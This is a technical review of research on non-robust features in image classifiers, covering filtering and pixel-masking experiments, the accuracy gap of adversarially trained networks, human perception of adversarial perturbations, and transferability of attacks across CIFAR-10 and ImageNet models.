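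Part of the 18-point loss may come from ripples and other filtering artefacts that were absent from the ordinary network's training images, rather than from missing information. The random filter removed far fewer components and still lowered the network's accuracy by six points. The network trained on randomly filtered images did even worse on low-pass images than the ordinary one, and training on all three versions closed nearly the whole gap.

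Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface regularities of a dataset instead of abstract concepts. Their results don't establish this, because a network that recognised animals by their outlines might also struggle if it were trained on sharp outlines and tested on blurred ones. Jo and Bengio support their claim that people can still recognise the objects with sample pictures rather than measurements of human accuracy. Depth made little difference, since a 92-layer network lost 20 points in the same test. On SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, the loss was about six points.

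In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) show eight CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly both in full and from the high-pass part alone, with a filter radius of 12. It misclassified the low-pass versions, which look almost identical to the originals. These examples show that a network can rely on detail that people barely notice, but not how often this happens, because Wang, Wu and colleagues chose images that fit the pattern.

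Wang and colleagues also trained new networks on only the low-pass or only the high-pass part of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on whole photographs. Their network trained on whole photographs scored 85.6%.

| Radius | Trained on low-pass images | Trained on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks correctly classified more than 93% of their own training images, but the ones trained on fine detail did little or no better than guessing on whole photographs. Wang and colleagues infer that coarse content generalises much better. The comparison is unfair to fine detail because whole photographs also contain strong coarse content, which networks trained on high-pass images were not trained to handle and which could mask any useful detail.

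A fairer test would use high-pass images for both training and testing. A comment in the Distill discussion of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues describes such a test on ImageNet. The filter was so strict that the pictures looked plain grey to people, yet networks still chose the right class out of 1,000 about half the time. ImageNet photographs therefore contain a great deal of class information in detail that people usually can't see. According to the same comment, this detail becomes conspicuous when the contrast is raised, so although it is faint, it may still mean something to people. CIFAR-10 may contain less of this information, because its tiny images have lost most of their fine detail.

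The low-pass results of the two CIFAR-10 studies also differ. Training without fine detail lowered accuracy by about one point at radius 11 in Jo and Bengio's study, but by about ten points at radius 12 in Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues' networks were weaker to begin with, and they rescaled the filtered images to the standard pixel range, which may have made ordinary test photographs less like the training images. The smaller loss is probably the better guide to how replaceable fine detail is, since it shows how well a well-trained network can do without it.

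Ordinary training doesn't begin with the faint signals, though it may add them later. Wang and colleagues tested a network during training on copies of its training images that had been low-pass filtered with a radius of only 4. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of these copies correctly. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels learned almost nothing from this coarse content, even though it eventually memorised its training images. The researchers suggest that learning the coarse, visible content reduces the error fastest because people chose the labels by looking at the pictures.

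### Fine detail need not be fragile

None of this measures non-robust features directly, because filtering usually changes an image much more than an adversarial attack does. Wang and colleagues point out that if a network labels x correctly and x_low incorrectly, it cannot be robust under any budget larger than the distance between the two images, but that distance may be large. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variation has a total L2 length of 0.2 × √3072, or about 11. Even if fine detail accounts for only 1% of the variance, deleting it changes the picture by an L2 distance of 1.1, more than twice the budget of 0.5 in the experiments on D_rand and D_det. A network could therefore depend on a texture that people cannot see at normal contrast but that is too strong for an attacker to reverse.

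Wang and colleagues also tested how far sensitivity to fine detail explains adversarial vulnerability. The first layer of an image classifier slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. A kernel responds weakly to fine detail if its neighbouring weights are similar. The kernels of adversarially trained networks looked smoother than those of standard ones. The researchers then smoothed a standard network's kernels by adding the values of neighbouring weights to each weight, without retraining the network.

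| Network | Unaltered test images | Under PGD, L∞ budget of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Standard, with smoothed kernels | 63.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% |

Smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy by 22 points and raised accuracy under attack by only eight. Retraining might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Still, most of the standard network's fragility remained, so that fragility must depend on more than the first layer's response to fine detail. Adversarial training did not make networks ignore fine detail entirely. With a radius of 4, the adversarially trained network was more sensitive to the high-pass part than the standard one.

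### Five per cent of the pixels

Another approach leaves some pixels unchanged and hides the rest. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that CIFAR-10 classifiers can give confident answers from scattered pixels in which people can make out almost nothing. They call this overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in a part of the image with no recognisable content.

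Backward selection chooses the pixels. It starts with the whole image and tries hiding each pixel in turn by replacing it with the average value over all images. It then permanently hides the pixel whose removal least reduces the network's confidence in its original answer, and repeats the search on the remaining pixels. This takes about 525,000 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. The last 5% of pixels left, about 51 of the 1,024, form the subset. Among images that the classifiers labelled with at least 99% confidence, the smallest subset that preserved this confidence averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image.

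| Network | Whole images | Selected 5%, no retraining | Selected 5%, retrained | Random 5%, no retraining | Random 5%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 10.1% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 53.7% |

Without retraining, the networks classified the selected subsets almost as accurately as whole photographs, and were on average slightly more confident about them. New networks trained only on selected subsets did equally well on the selected subsets of test images. Carter and colleagues therefore argue that the subsets contain real statistical signals that also hold in the test set, not just inputs that trigger unjustified confidence in one network.

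For comparison, four volunteers classified 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw the images first with 5% of the pixels visible, then with 30%, then with 50%. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, compared with about 94% for people looking at whole CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy with 5% of the pixels was above chance, probably because a few blue dots are enough to suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird.

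Only four people took part, and they received no training images, so practice might have helped them. A more serious problem is that backward selection chose each subset to suit one network. There are more than 10^80 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and backward selection searches for one that keeps that network's answer unchanged. Other networks are a better comparison with people, and they also did badly. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on subsets that the first classified with 94.8% accuracy. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 scored 27.5%. So most of the accuracy gap between the volunteers and the first ResNet18 also exists between that network and similar networks.

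### The choice of pixels carries information

The retraining test showed that new networks could learn from the subsets, but this may not answer the objection, because the position of the surviving pixels may reveal the class even if their colours don't. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a selection method hides all the pixels that show the object. A new network can still get every answer right by checking which side is blank.

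They express this in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the list of hidden positions) and x′ the masked image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is the quantity researchers want to measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third corrects for the second, but it drops to zero if the mask can be read off the masked image, as it can when every hidden pixel has the same special value. Carter and colleagues used a fixed value.

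The effect can be large. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes a test with five handwritten digits and four solid rectangles added to each picture. A network learned to choose masks that kept some rectangles and often left out the digit entirely, yet the classifier given the masked pictures was still about 99% accurate. When the researchers uncovered more patches at random, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

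Rong and colleagues studied other ways of selecting pixels, so their work doesn't show directly that leakage explains the CIFAR-10 results. But the results themselves suggest it. Carter and colleagues also trained each type of network on subsets chosen by the other types:

| Network trained on the subsets | Chosen by ResNet20 | Chosen by ResNet18 | Chosen by VGG16 | Same network on whole images |
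|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49% | 94.88% | 92.05% | 92.52% |
| ResNet18 | 92.53% | 94.96% | 92.57% | 95.17% |
| VGG16 | 92.47% | 94.88% | 92.60% | 93.69% |

Accuracy on pixel subsets depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels. Given subsets chosen by the ResNet18, a ResNet20 was more accurate with 5% of each image than with whole images. The 51 pixels alone are unlikely to explain this. The ResNet18 had processed the whole test image and kept the pixels that supported its own prediction, so its selection carried information about that prediction. Carter and colleagues interpret the same figures as evidence that the subsets contain predictive signals that don't depend on the architecture. This may be partly true, but the figures can't separate the contribution of the pixels from that of the selection.

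The random subsets avoid the problem because their positions have nothing to do with the class. Networks retrained on them reached 50% to 54% accuracy, which is good evidence that about 50 scattered pixels contain far more information about the class than one might expect. Colour and rough layout may account for much of it. The volunteers saw only selected subsets, so their results don't show how well people could do on random ones after some practice.

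Networks trained on selected subsets scored only between 21% and 42% on whole photographs, or between 11% and 14% if training included the usual random crops and flips. Carter and colleagues caution that whole images are very unlike what these networks trained on, and that the networks may not use the same features as ordinary ones. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what share of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from such signals.

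On ImageNet, the choice of pixels mattered less. The Inception v3 network scored 77.2% on whole images. After retraining, it scored 71.4% on the selected tenth of the pixels and 64.5% on a random tenth. The selected pixels often lay near the borders of the picture, outside the object. In a photo of a pizza, they included the plate and the table, which people can easily see in the full image.

### Unreadable but robust

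A pattern that people can't recognise in isolation is not necessarily a non-robust feature. Non-robustness concerns small changes to an image, and hiding 95% of the pixels is a very large change. A person's failure to recognise an airplane from the remaining 51 pixels doesn't show how easily an attacker could alter those pixels.

A feature that measures the average blueness of 51 pixels might help to tell airplanes from frogs. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can shift this average by at most 0.5/√51, or about 0.07, by changing the blue value of each pixel equally. If airplanes are typically 0.15 above the dividing line between the classes and frogs 0.15 below it, the attack leaves both on the correct side on average. The feature is then robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, although a person shown only the 51 pixels would have trouble naming the object.

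Carter and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group also made confident predictions from sparse, meaningless-looking subsets of pixels. Adversarial training penalises features that small changes can reverse, but it does not require a network to use the whole object. The pixel subsets are therefore evidence that classifiers can use images very differently from people, but not that they use fragile signals.

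### The accuracy gap between standard and robust classifiers

If adversarial training stops a network from using fragile signals, the drop in accuracy on unaltered images might show how much those signals contribute. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 99.44% as the reference accuracy of a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, which means 56 errors on the 10,000 test images. The robust classifiers it compares for an L∞ budget of 8/255 score between 82% and 94% on unaltered images, so even the best make about 600 errors. For an L2 budget of 0.5, a leading robust network scores 95.51% on unaltered images (449 errors) and 87.28% under attack.

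The upper end of the L∞ range agrees with *Auto-ART* (2026), which reproduces entries from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, as of March 2026. One classifier scores 93.69% on unaltered images and 63.89% under attack. Another scores slightly higher under attack, at 66.10%, but lower on unaltered images, at 88.74%.

The winners of two separate contests may differ in size, design and training data as well as in robustness, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The older comparison by Ilyas and colleagues is closer to one, and its gap of 4.4 points is similar to the current gap of 3.9 points for the same L2 budget.

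The accuracy gap between ordinary and robust classifiers can have more than one cause, even in a controlled comparison. On the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, robust classifiers lose accuracy because they must ignore the weak inputs, and more data would not help. But a robust classifier might also be less accurate because robustness is harder to learn and 50,000 images are too few. In that case, the gap would be weak evidence of how much ordinary classifiers use fragile signals.

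In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that adversarial training needs more data than standard training and benefits more from additional data. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, which has too little data for adversarial training, they ranked the training images by how often a network got them wrong during training and tracked the 10,000 hardest. Late in adversarial training, the network began to fit the altered versions of these images, and its accuracy on altered test images began to fall rapidly. In standard training, test accuracy barely declined at the same stage. They conclude that adversarial training fits the hardest images mainly by memorising their labels.

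This looks like a shortage of data, but it also fits the other explanation. Some images may be hard for a robust network because only fragile signals indicate their class. If adversarial training makes those signals unusable, the network can only memorise these images. We can't tell from the difficulty of the images which explanation is right.

Synthetic images offer a better test. Researchers train an image generator on the CIFAR-10 training set and add a large number of its pictures to adversarial training. The generator has seen only the original 50,000 photographs, so any improvement suggests that adversarial training on those photographs alone had not extracted all the useful information in them. The network that scores 66.10% under attack in *Auto-ART* was trained with such images. Lee and colleagues' network, which had ordinary adversarial training, scored 51.80% under attack. Its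 accuracy on unaltered images was 87.19%, only 1.6 points below that of the network trained with synthetic images.

The two networks also differ in size, and the tests may have used different attacks, so the difference in results can't all be attributed to synthetic images. Still, more training images and larger networks seem to fix much of the weakness under attack. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has been harder to reduce. For the L∞ budget of 8/255, robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images has risen from 87.3% in 2017 to about 94%. But standard classifiers have also improved, from about 95% to 99.44%, so the gap has narrowed only from about eight points to between five and six.

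A shortage of data thus explains part of the original gap, and perhaps some of what remains. To that extent, the gap is too large as an estimate of how much fragile signals add to accuracy. But it could be too small as an estimate of how much ordinary classifiers use them, because a robust classifier can learn substitutes during training. Jo and Bengio's low-pass networks learned substitutes for fine detail and lost about one point of accuracy, while the ordinary network lost 18 when that detail was removed. Similarly, a standard classifier could use fragile signals for many of its decisions even if a robust classifier reached nearly the same accuracy without them.

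### Images that only one classifier gets right

The accuracy gap also shows only the net effect of fragile signals, which may help a standard classifier on some images and mislead it on others. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of image among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.0.

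| Which network is right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The standard network is 5.7 points more accurate overall, but it misclassifies 2,140 images that the robust network gets right. Zhang and colleagues propose that fragile signals in these images point to the wrong class, and call such signals natural jammers.

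To test this, they removed fine detail with a low-pass filter. With a filter radius of 50 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard network correctly classified 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had got right before, and 85.1% of those that both had got right. On images that only the standard network had got right, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% with a stricter filter of radius 30. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar in COCO, a dataset for locating objects in photographs. In 1,684 pictures, a network recognised some objects better after the fine detail was removed.

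The way the groups were formed guarantees part of these large changes. The researchers defined the groups so that the standard network starts with 0% accuracy on one and 100% on another, so any change in accuracy after filtering must be a rise in the first and a fall in the second. The network may also have been close to choosing a different class for many of these images, in which case almost any disturbance would change its answer.

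Ordinary disagreement between networks would also produce groups like these. Two standard networks trained from different random starting weights will each be right on some images that the other gets wrong, even though neither is immune to fragile signals. The obvious control is to repeat the count and the filtering test with two standard networks of similar accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

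Some of Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that ordinary disagreement plays a large part. When they trimmed 2% of each image at the edges and enlarged the rest, 738 of the 2,140 images that only the robust network had classified correctly left that group, and 873 others joined it. They take this as a sign that jamming depends on a precise alignment between an image's fine detail and its layout. But convolutional networks can change their answers when an image shifts by only a few pixels, and the answers most likely to change first would be those where two classes had scored almost equally.

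The size of the group is also revealing. The table shows what happened when they used ResNet-50s trained with different L2 budgets.

| L2 budget in training | Robust network's accuracy | Only the standard network is right | Only the robust network is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 1.0 | 70.4% | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| 3.0 | 62.8% | 16.9% | 3.6% |

The share of these images stays at around 4%, falling slightly as the budget grows. If the robust network succeeded on them because it ignored misleading fragile signals, a larger budget might be expected to increase their share. The robust network also becomes less accurate overall, which could hide such an increase, but the share might also stay roughly constant if most of these images reflect ordinary disagreement.

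Isolating a jamming signal and showing that it causes the error would be the best evidence against a purely statistical explanation. Zhang and colleagues tried to transplant the fine detail of jammed images onto pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the new picture the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, little more than the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 classes at random. The procedure itself was not at fault, because the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases when they put a jammed image back together from its own parts. They conclude that the detail misleads the network only in its original setting, but the result is equally compatible with most of these images having no separate misleading signal.

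If ordinary disagreement adds about the same number of images to both groups, subtracting one group from the other cancels it out. The remaining 5.7-point difference is just the accuracy gap between the two networks, which a shortage of training data could also have widened.

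## Can people perceive or understand these features?

Ilyas and colleagues call the features behind their results imperceptible, but they support this with sample images, not with tests on people. "Imperceptible" can also mean several things. If PGD adds a faint cat pattern to a photograph of a truck, viewers may not notice any change, or may notice one without connecting it to cats. Viewers who can't name the class might still be slightly more inclined to answer "cat" when forced to decide quickly. Viewers whom the pattern doesn't influence at all might learn to use it after a few hundred examples with feedback. Each claim needs its own experiment, because a person can fail at one of these tasks and succeed at another.

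### Noticing a change and naming its class

Some adversarial changes are certainly invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the well-known example of a network that mistakes a panda for a gibbon after a change too small for an 8-bit image file to store. According to the paper, people see no meaningful structure in this change even when it is magnified enough to see.

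The changes in D_rand and D_det are larger. If PGD spreads them evenly, they are a little over two of the 255 steps, so a screen can display them. To find out whether people notice them, researchers would have to ask viewers to tell altered images from originals.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an image, and concluded that people can do this for several kinds of adversarial image. Some were "fooling images", which contain no recognisable object but which a network confidently assigns to a familiar class. Others were handwritten digits in which the attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels, often covering important parts of the digit. Zhou and Firestone saw this as a limitation and went on to use natural photographs with a localised attack, which can make a network label a daisy as a jaguar by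 changing only 2% of the pixels, near the border of the picture.

The altered area is small, but the changes inside it can be large. In a CIFAR-10 image, 2% of the pixels is about 20 pixels, or 61 colour values. Changing each value by half the brightness range gives an L2 change of 0.5 × √61, or about 3.9, nearly eight times the budget for D_det. People who can interpret a visible patch in a corner may still be unable to interpret a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. The participants also knew they were guessing a machine's answer, so a correct guess doesn't mean the daisy looked like a jaguar to them.

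### Influence on quick judgements

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes affect what people see at a glance. Their 38 participants classified ImageNet photographs shown for 63 or 71 milliseconds and followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. In each session, people chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The short exposure kept people from scoring perfectly even on unaltered photographs, which made small effects measurable. It also left the brain little time for feedback between visual areas, a process that the networks in the study lack.

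To make patterns that might also affect people, the researchers attacked ten networks at once. They gave each network a filter that blurred the image towards its edges, as human vision does away from the centre of gaze. The patterns had an L∞ size of 32/255, large enough for people to notice. As a control, the researchers turned each pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upright patterns fooled two other networks on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the class and the test, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5%.

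The table counts the participants who were less accurate with the upright patterns than in each comparison.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered images | Less accurate than with flipped patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Average accuracy was also lower with upright patterns than with flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

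Flipping is an imperfect control because the flipped pattern no longer lines up with the edges in the photograph. An upright pattern might blur a dog's outline without making the dog look more like a cat. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran another test in which neither answer was right. They might show an airplane altered towards "dog" or "cat", with a slightly larger change of 40/255, and ask people to choose between dog and cat. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the image had been altered towards significantly more than half the time, which blurring alone can't explain. The bias was significant among quick responses but not among slow ones.

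With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. The study therefore shows only that patterns shared by many networks can influence a hurried judgement. The effect seems to depend on how many networks share the pattern. In an informal comparison using one picture of a cat, the altered version looked less like a dog when the researchers attacked fewer networks. The changes in D_det come from a PGD attack on only one network, so they may affect people less.

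Several of the same researchers later studied less conspicuous changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that these can influence people too, although an observer might dismiss such a change as a harmless imaging artefact. A change may therefore influence people even if they see nothing meaningful in it. A bias in people's choices is still a much weaker effect than a network's confident errors, such as labelling an altered elephant "clock".

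None of these studies showed people CIFAR-10 images altered within the budget used for D_rand and D_det. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of 32 steps per value, about 14 times the change that budget allows when it is spread evenly over an image. The sizes are not directly comparable, because weak evidence can add up over more pixels in a larger photograph. The experiments make it unsafe to assume that people are immune to adversarial patterns, but they didn't measure how people respond to the ones in D_det.

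### Learning a feature that networks learn

People might fail to use a feature simply because they have had no practice. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, gave people and networks the same new classification task. Each artificial image consisted of coloured patches arranged in five bars, and the arrangement of the bars formed a shape. There were five classes, so guessing gave 20%. Each class had its own shape and a second feature that also identified it:

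- the position and colour of one patch
- the colour of one bar
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

Each of these features had its own group of 25 people, who saw 300 training images for one second each and received feedback after every answer. Test images then separated the two features, for instance by scattering the bars so that only the second remained.

People learned the shape and ignored the position of the patch, the colour of the bar and the size of the patches. On scattered images with these features, they scored between 20% and 24%. A ResNet-50 did much better on the same images and relied more on the second feature than on the shape. Removing the shape from a fifth of the training images made the second feature the more reliable one. The network then relied on it almost exclusively, but people still scored no better than chance with the same three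 features. The colour of the whole figure was the exception, with 13 of the 25 people relying on it when it was as reliable as the shape, and 18 when it was more reliable.

Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape in case it was distracting people. People now learned the overall colour (98.7%) and to some extent the patch size (52.4%), but they still could not learn the bar's colour (21.5%) or the patch's position (17.5%). The network learned all four. In a final experiment, the researchers told new participants what the feature was, highlighted it in examples, tripled the viewing time and offered more money, but accuracy for the bar and the patch stayed at chance.

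The features were clearly visible. In a pilot study, people who had to remember a patch's position and find it again in another image typically missed its centre by only a quarter of its width. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lay in memory, because a person would have to remember the colours of all five bars and compare them across many images to discover which bar matters.

People didn't learn from a brightly coloured bar, even though it would survive small changes to the pixels, which weakens the link between fragile features and features that people can't use. The comparison with networks is somewhat uneven, because the ResNet-50 trained on 2,000 images until its error stopped falling, while people saw a few hundred. The last experiment also had only ten people per feature. Malhotra and colleagues accept that much more practice might help with some features, such as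 patch size. They didn't train people on images altered by PGD in any of their experiments, so it remains unclear whether people could learn anything from D_det.

### CIFAR-10 images with a telling mask or pixel

Two related studies added artificial features to CIFAR-10 images. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019) enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels and gave each class its own mark. In one version, every training image of a class received the same faint noise mask. In another, about 5% of the pixels turned black or white in a pattern specific to the class. In the most extreme version, the position and colour of a single pixel out of 50,176 identified the class.

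Networks trained on these images classified test images almost perfectly when the test images carried the usual marks. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers swapped the marks between classes, and was at chance without any marks. The networks had therefore ignored the animals and vehicles completely, although all of them were pretrained on ImageNet.

Networks came to depend on a pixel that indicated the class even when they had learned to recognise objects. When only three classes had such a pixel, a network classified the other seven from their normal content with nearly 90% accuracy but still depended on the pixel for the three. Another network first learned ordinary CIFAR-10 and then trained on the same images with the pixels added. Afterwards it could hardly classify images without the pixel.

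The faint noise mask, whose content is known exactly, is a non-robust feature under the common L∞ budget of 8/255 because it is useful on unaltered images but an attacker can reverse it. The mask shifts each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 steps, so an attacker can replace the dog mask with the cat mask without changing any pixel by more than 8. The same attacker could barely change the colour of the single pixel, which *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020) describes as nearly invisible to the naked eye. A feature can therefore escape people's notice and still be robust under a standard budget.

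Malhotra and Bowers suggest that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may already contain similar marks, because the way people take and collect photographs leaves biases in a dataset. Their experiments show that networks would use such marks, but don't show that these datasets contain them. The marks planted in the experiments identified the class perfectly, which natural ones might not do. When the researchers let the marks vary from image to image, the networks still relied on them heavily.

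Neither study measured how well people see or learn the marks. In the 2020 study, Malhotra and colleagues state that people find the noise masks difficult to tell apart, but they offer only example pictures. They also tested one possible reason why people might ignore such marks, by replacing a network's first layer with fixed Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes roughly as cells in the early visual cortex do. The network then relied much less on the masks and pixels, though its overall accuracy also fell. If human vision discards a pattern at this stage, practice will not teach people to use it, but if the obstacle is memory, as with the coloured bars, written notes might be enough to overcome it.

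### Small parts of meaningful patterns

A non-robust feature might also be a fragment of something that people recognise easily. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish three kinds of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people can interpret, such as the overall form of a dog.
- Type B features are fragile and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
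- Type C features are fragile and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the recognisable object.

Springer and colleagues propose that many fragile features in standard networks are type B. They call this entanglement, because the fragile feature and the robust one depend on the same part of the picture. A fur texture that helps a network recognise cats would also be type B if small changes could reverse its effect. The noise masks of Malhotra and Bowers are clearly type C.

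Springer and colleagues looked for entanglement in CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-50s on their own versions of D_rand and D_det, then testing them on test images rebuilt by the method used for D_R. In principle, each rebuilt image contains only robust features that indicate its class. A network that has learned only type C features should do no better than guessing, while type B features might still respond to the fragments they share with robust patterns. The last five columns give accuracy on images rebuilt with classifiers trained for different L2 budgets, where 0 means standard training.

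| Training set | Ordinary test images | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| D_rand | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| D_det | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

Springer and colleagues conclude that type B features must be present, because the networks trained on D_rand and D_det scored above 10% on images rebuilt with robust classifiers. The evidence for this is weak on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on D_rand scored 21% to 23%, no higher than the 23.5% that Goh obtained from leaked robust features. D_det controls for most leakage, but networks trained on it scored only 11% to 14%. A network that could only tell animals from vehicles could score about 16% if the labels shifted as they did in the original D_det. The rebuilt images may also contain unrelated fragile signals,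 since nobody can check every feature that the search leaves behind.

The same test gave a clearer result on ImageNet-9, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images in nine animal classes. The network trained on D_det scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images rebuilt with robust classifiers, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. The set has no vehicles, so the network's score cannot be explained by an ability to tell vehicles from animals. Crawford and colleagues found that robust features seem to be partly built from fragile ones, which also fits the idea of entanglement. But we cannot tell from either result how many of the fragile features in CIFAR-10 are fragments of noses and whiskers and how many are artefacts.

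### Why slightly robust networks fool the most others

Springer and colleagues found that an ordinary network recognised 79.9% of the images rebuilt with a classifier adversarially trained with a budget of 1/16, but only 58.3% of those rebuilt with another standard classifier. Accuracy was highest at a budget of 1/32. A little adversarial training seems to make a network rely more on features that other networks also use.

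If so, attacks on a slightly robust network should transfer well. Springer and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-50s for different budgets and attacked them with L2 changes of up to 2. Changes aimed at a particular wrong class hardly transferred from a standard ResNet-50 but transferred far more often from one trained for a budget of about 1/16. The improvement was small when any wrong answer counted as a success. Transfer declined again as the training budget grew further.

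*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) repeated the experiment with more kinds of network. The researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make a ResNet-50 give a chosen class, allowing L∞ changes of up to 16/255, and counted how often other networks gave that class. These included VGG16 and DenseNet-121, which are convolutional networks like ResNet-50; ViT, a vision transformer; and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with written descriptions instead of fixed class labels.

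| L2 budget used to train the attacked network | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks on the convolutional networks worked best with a training budget of about 0.1, while attacks on the two transformer-based networks worked better with a budget of 1. According to Springer and colleagues, two standard networks may have few features in common, but a slightly robust network shares features with all standard networks. Training with a larger budget makes the network ignore many fragile features that standard networks still use, so attacks made on it no longer exploit them.

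Entanglement would explain this pattern. Different networks might learn different fragments of a dog, while a slightly robust network learns larger pieces that contain many of those fragments. Another possible explanation is that mild adversarial training removes the quirks that Nakkiran exploited and leaves only features that every network learns from the data, including dataset artefacts. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could show people the transferable changes, perhaps at higher contrast, and ask whether they recognise parts of the target class.

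### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Many tools try to explain a network's answer, for example by highlighting the pixels that affected it most. Some also constrain the explanation to make it easier to understand. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such constraints hide patterns the network uses. As long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, they say, we can't expect an explanation of it to be both faithful to the classifier and meaningful to people. They propose training networks to use features people can understand.

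A mathematical model in the same paper shows how a faithful explanation could look meaningless. Images of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, come from normal distributions centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the inputs vary. The most accurate classifier weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹μ. A tool that highlights the most influential inputs would display these weights, which can differ from μ, the pattern a person sees when comparing typical images of the two classes.

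Suppose there are two independent inputs. A strong input has a class average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a faint one has a class average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative about the class, but dividing by the variance gives the strong input a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 10. The faint input would dominate the highlighted picture, even though the visible difference between the classes is almost entirely in the strong one. Adversarial training replaces Σ with

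Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The angle between the classifier's weights and the visible difference μ falls from 79 to 35 degrees. This agrees with an observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the sensitivities of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

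The argument depends on ordinary classifiers relying on fragile features, but filtering and masking experiments have not shown how often they do. If a classifier needs such features for only some images, an explanation of its answers on the others could be both faithful and meaningful.

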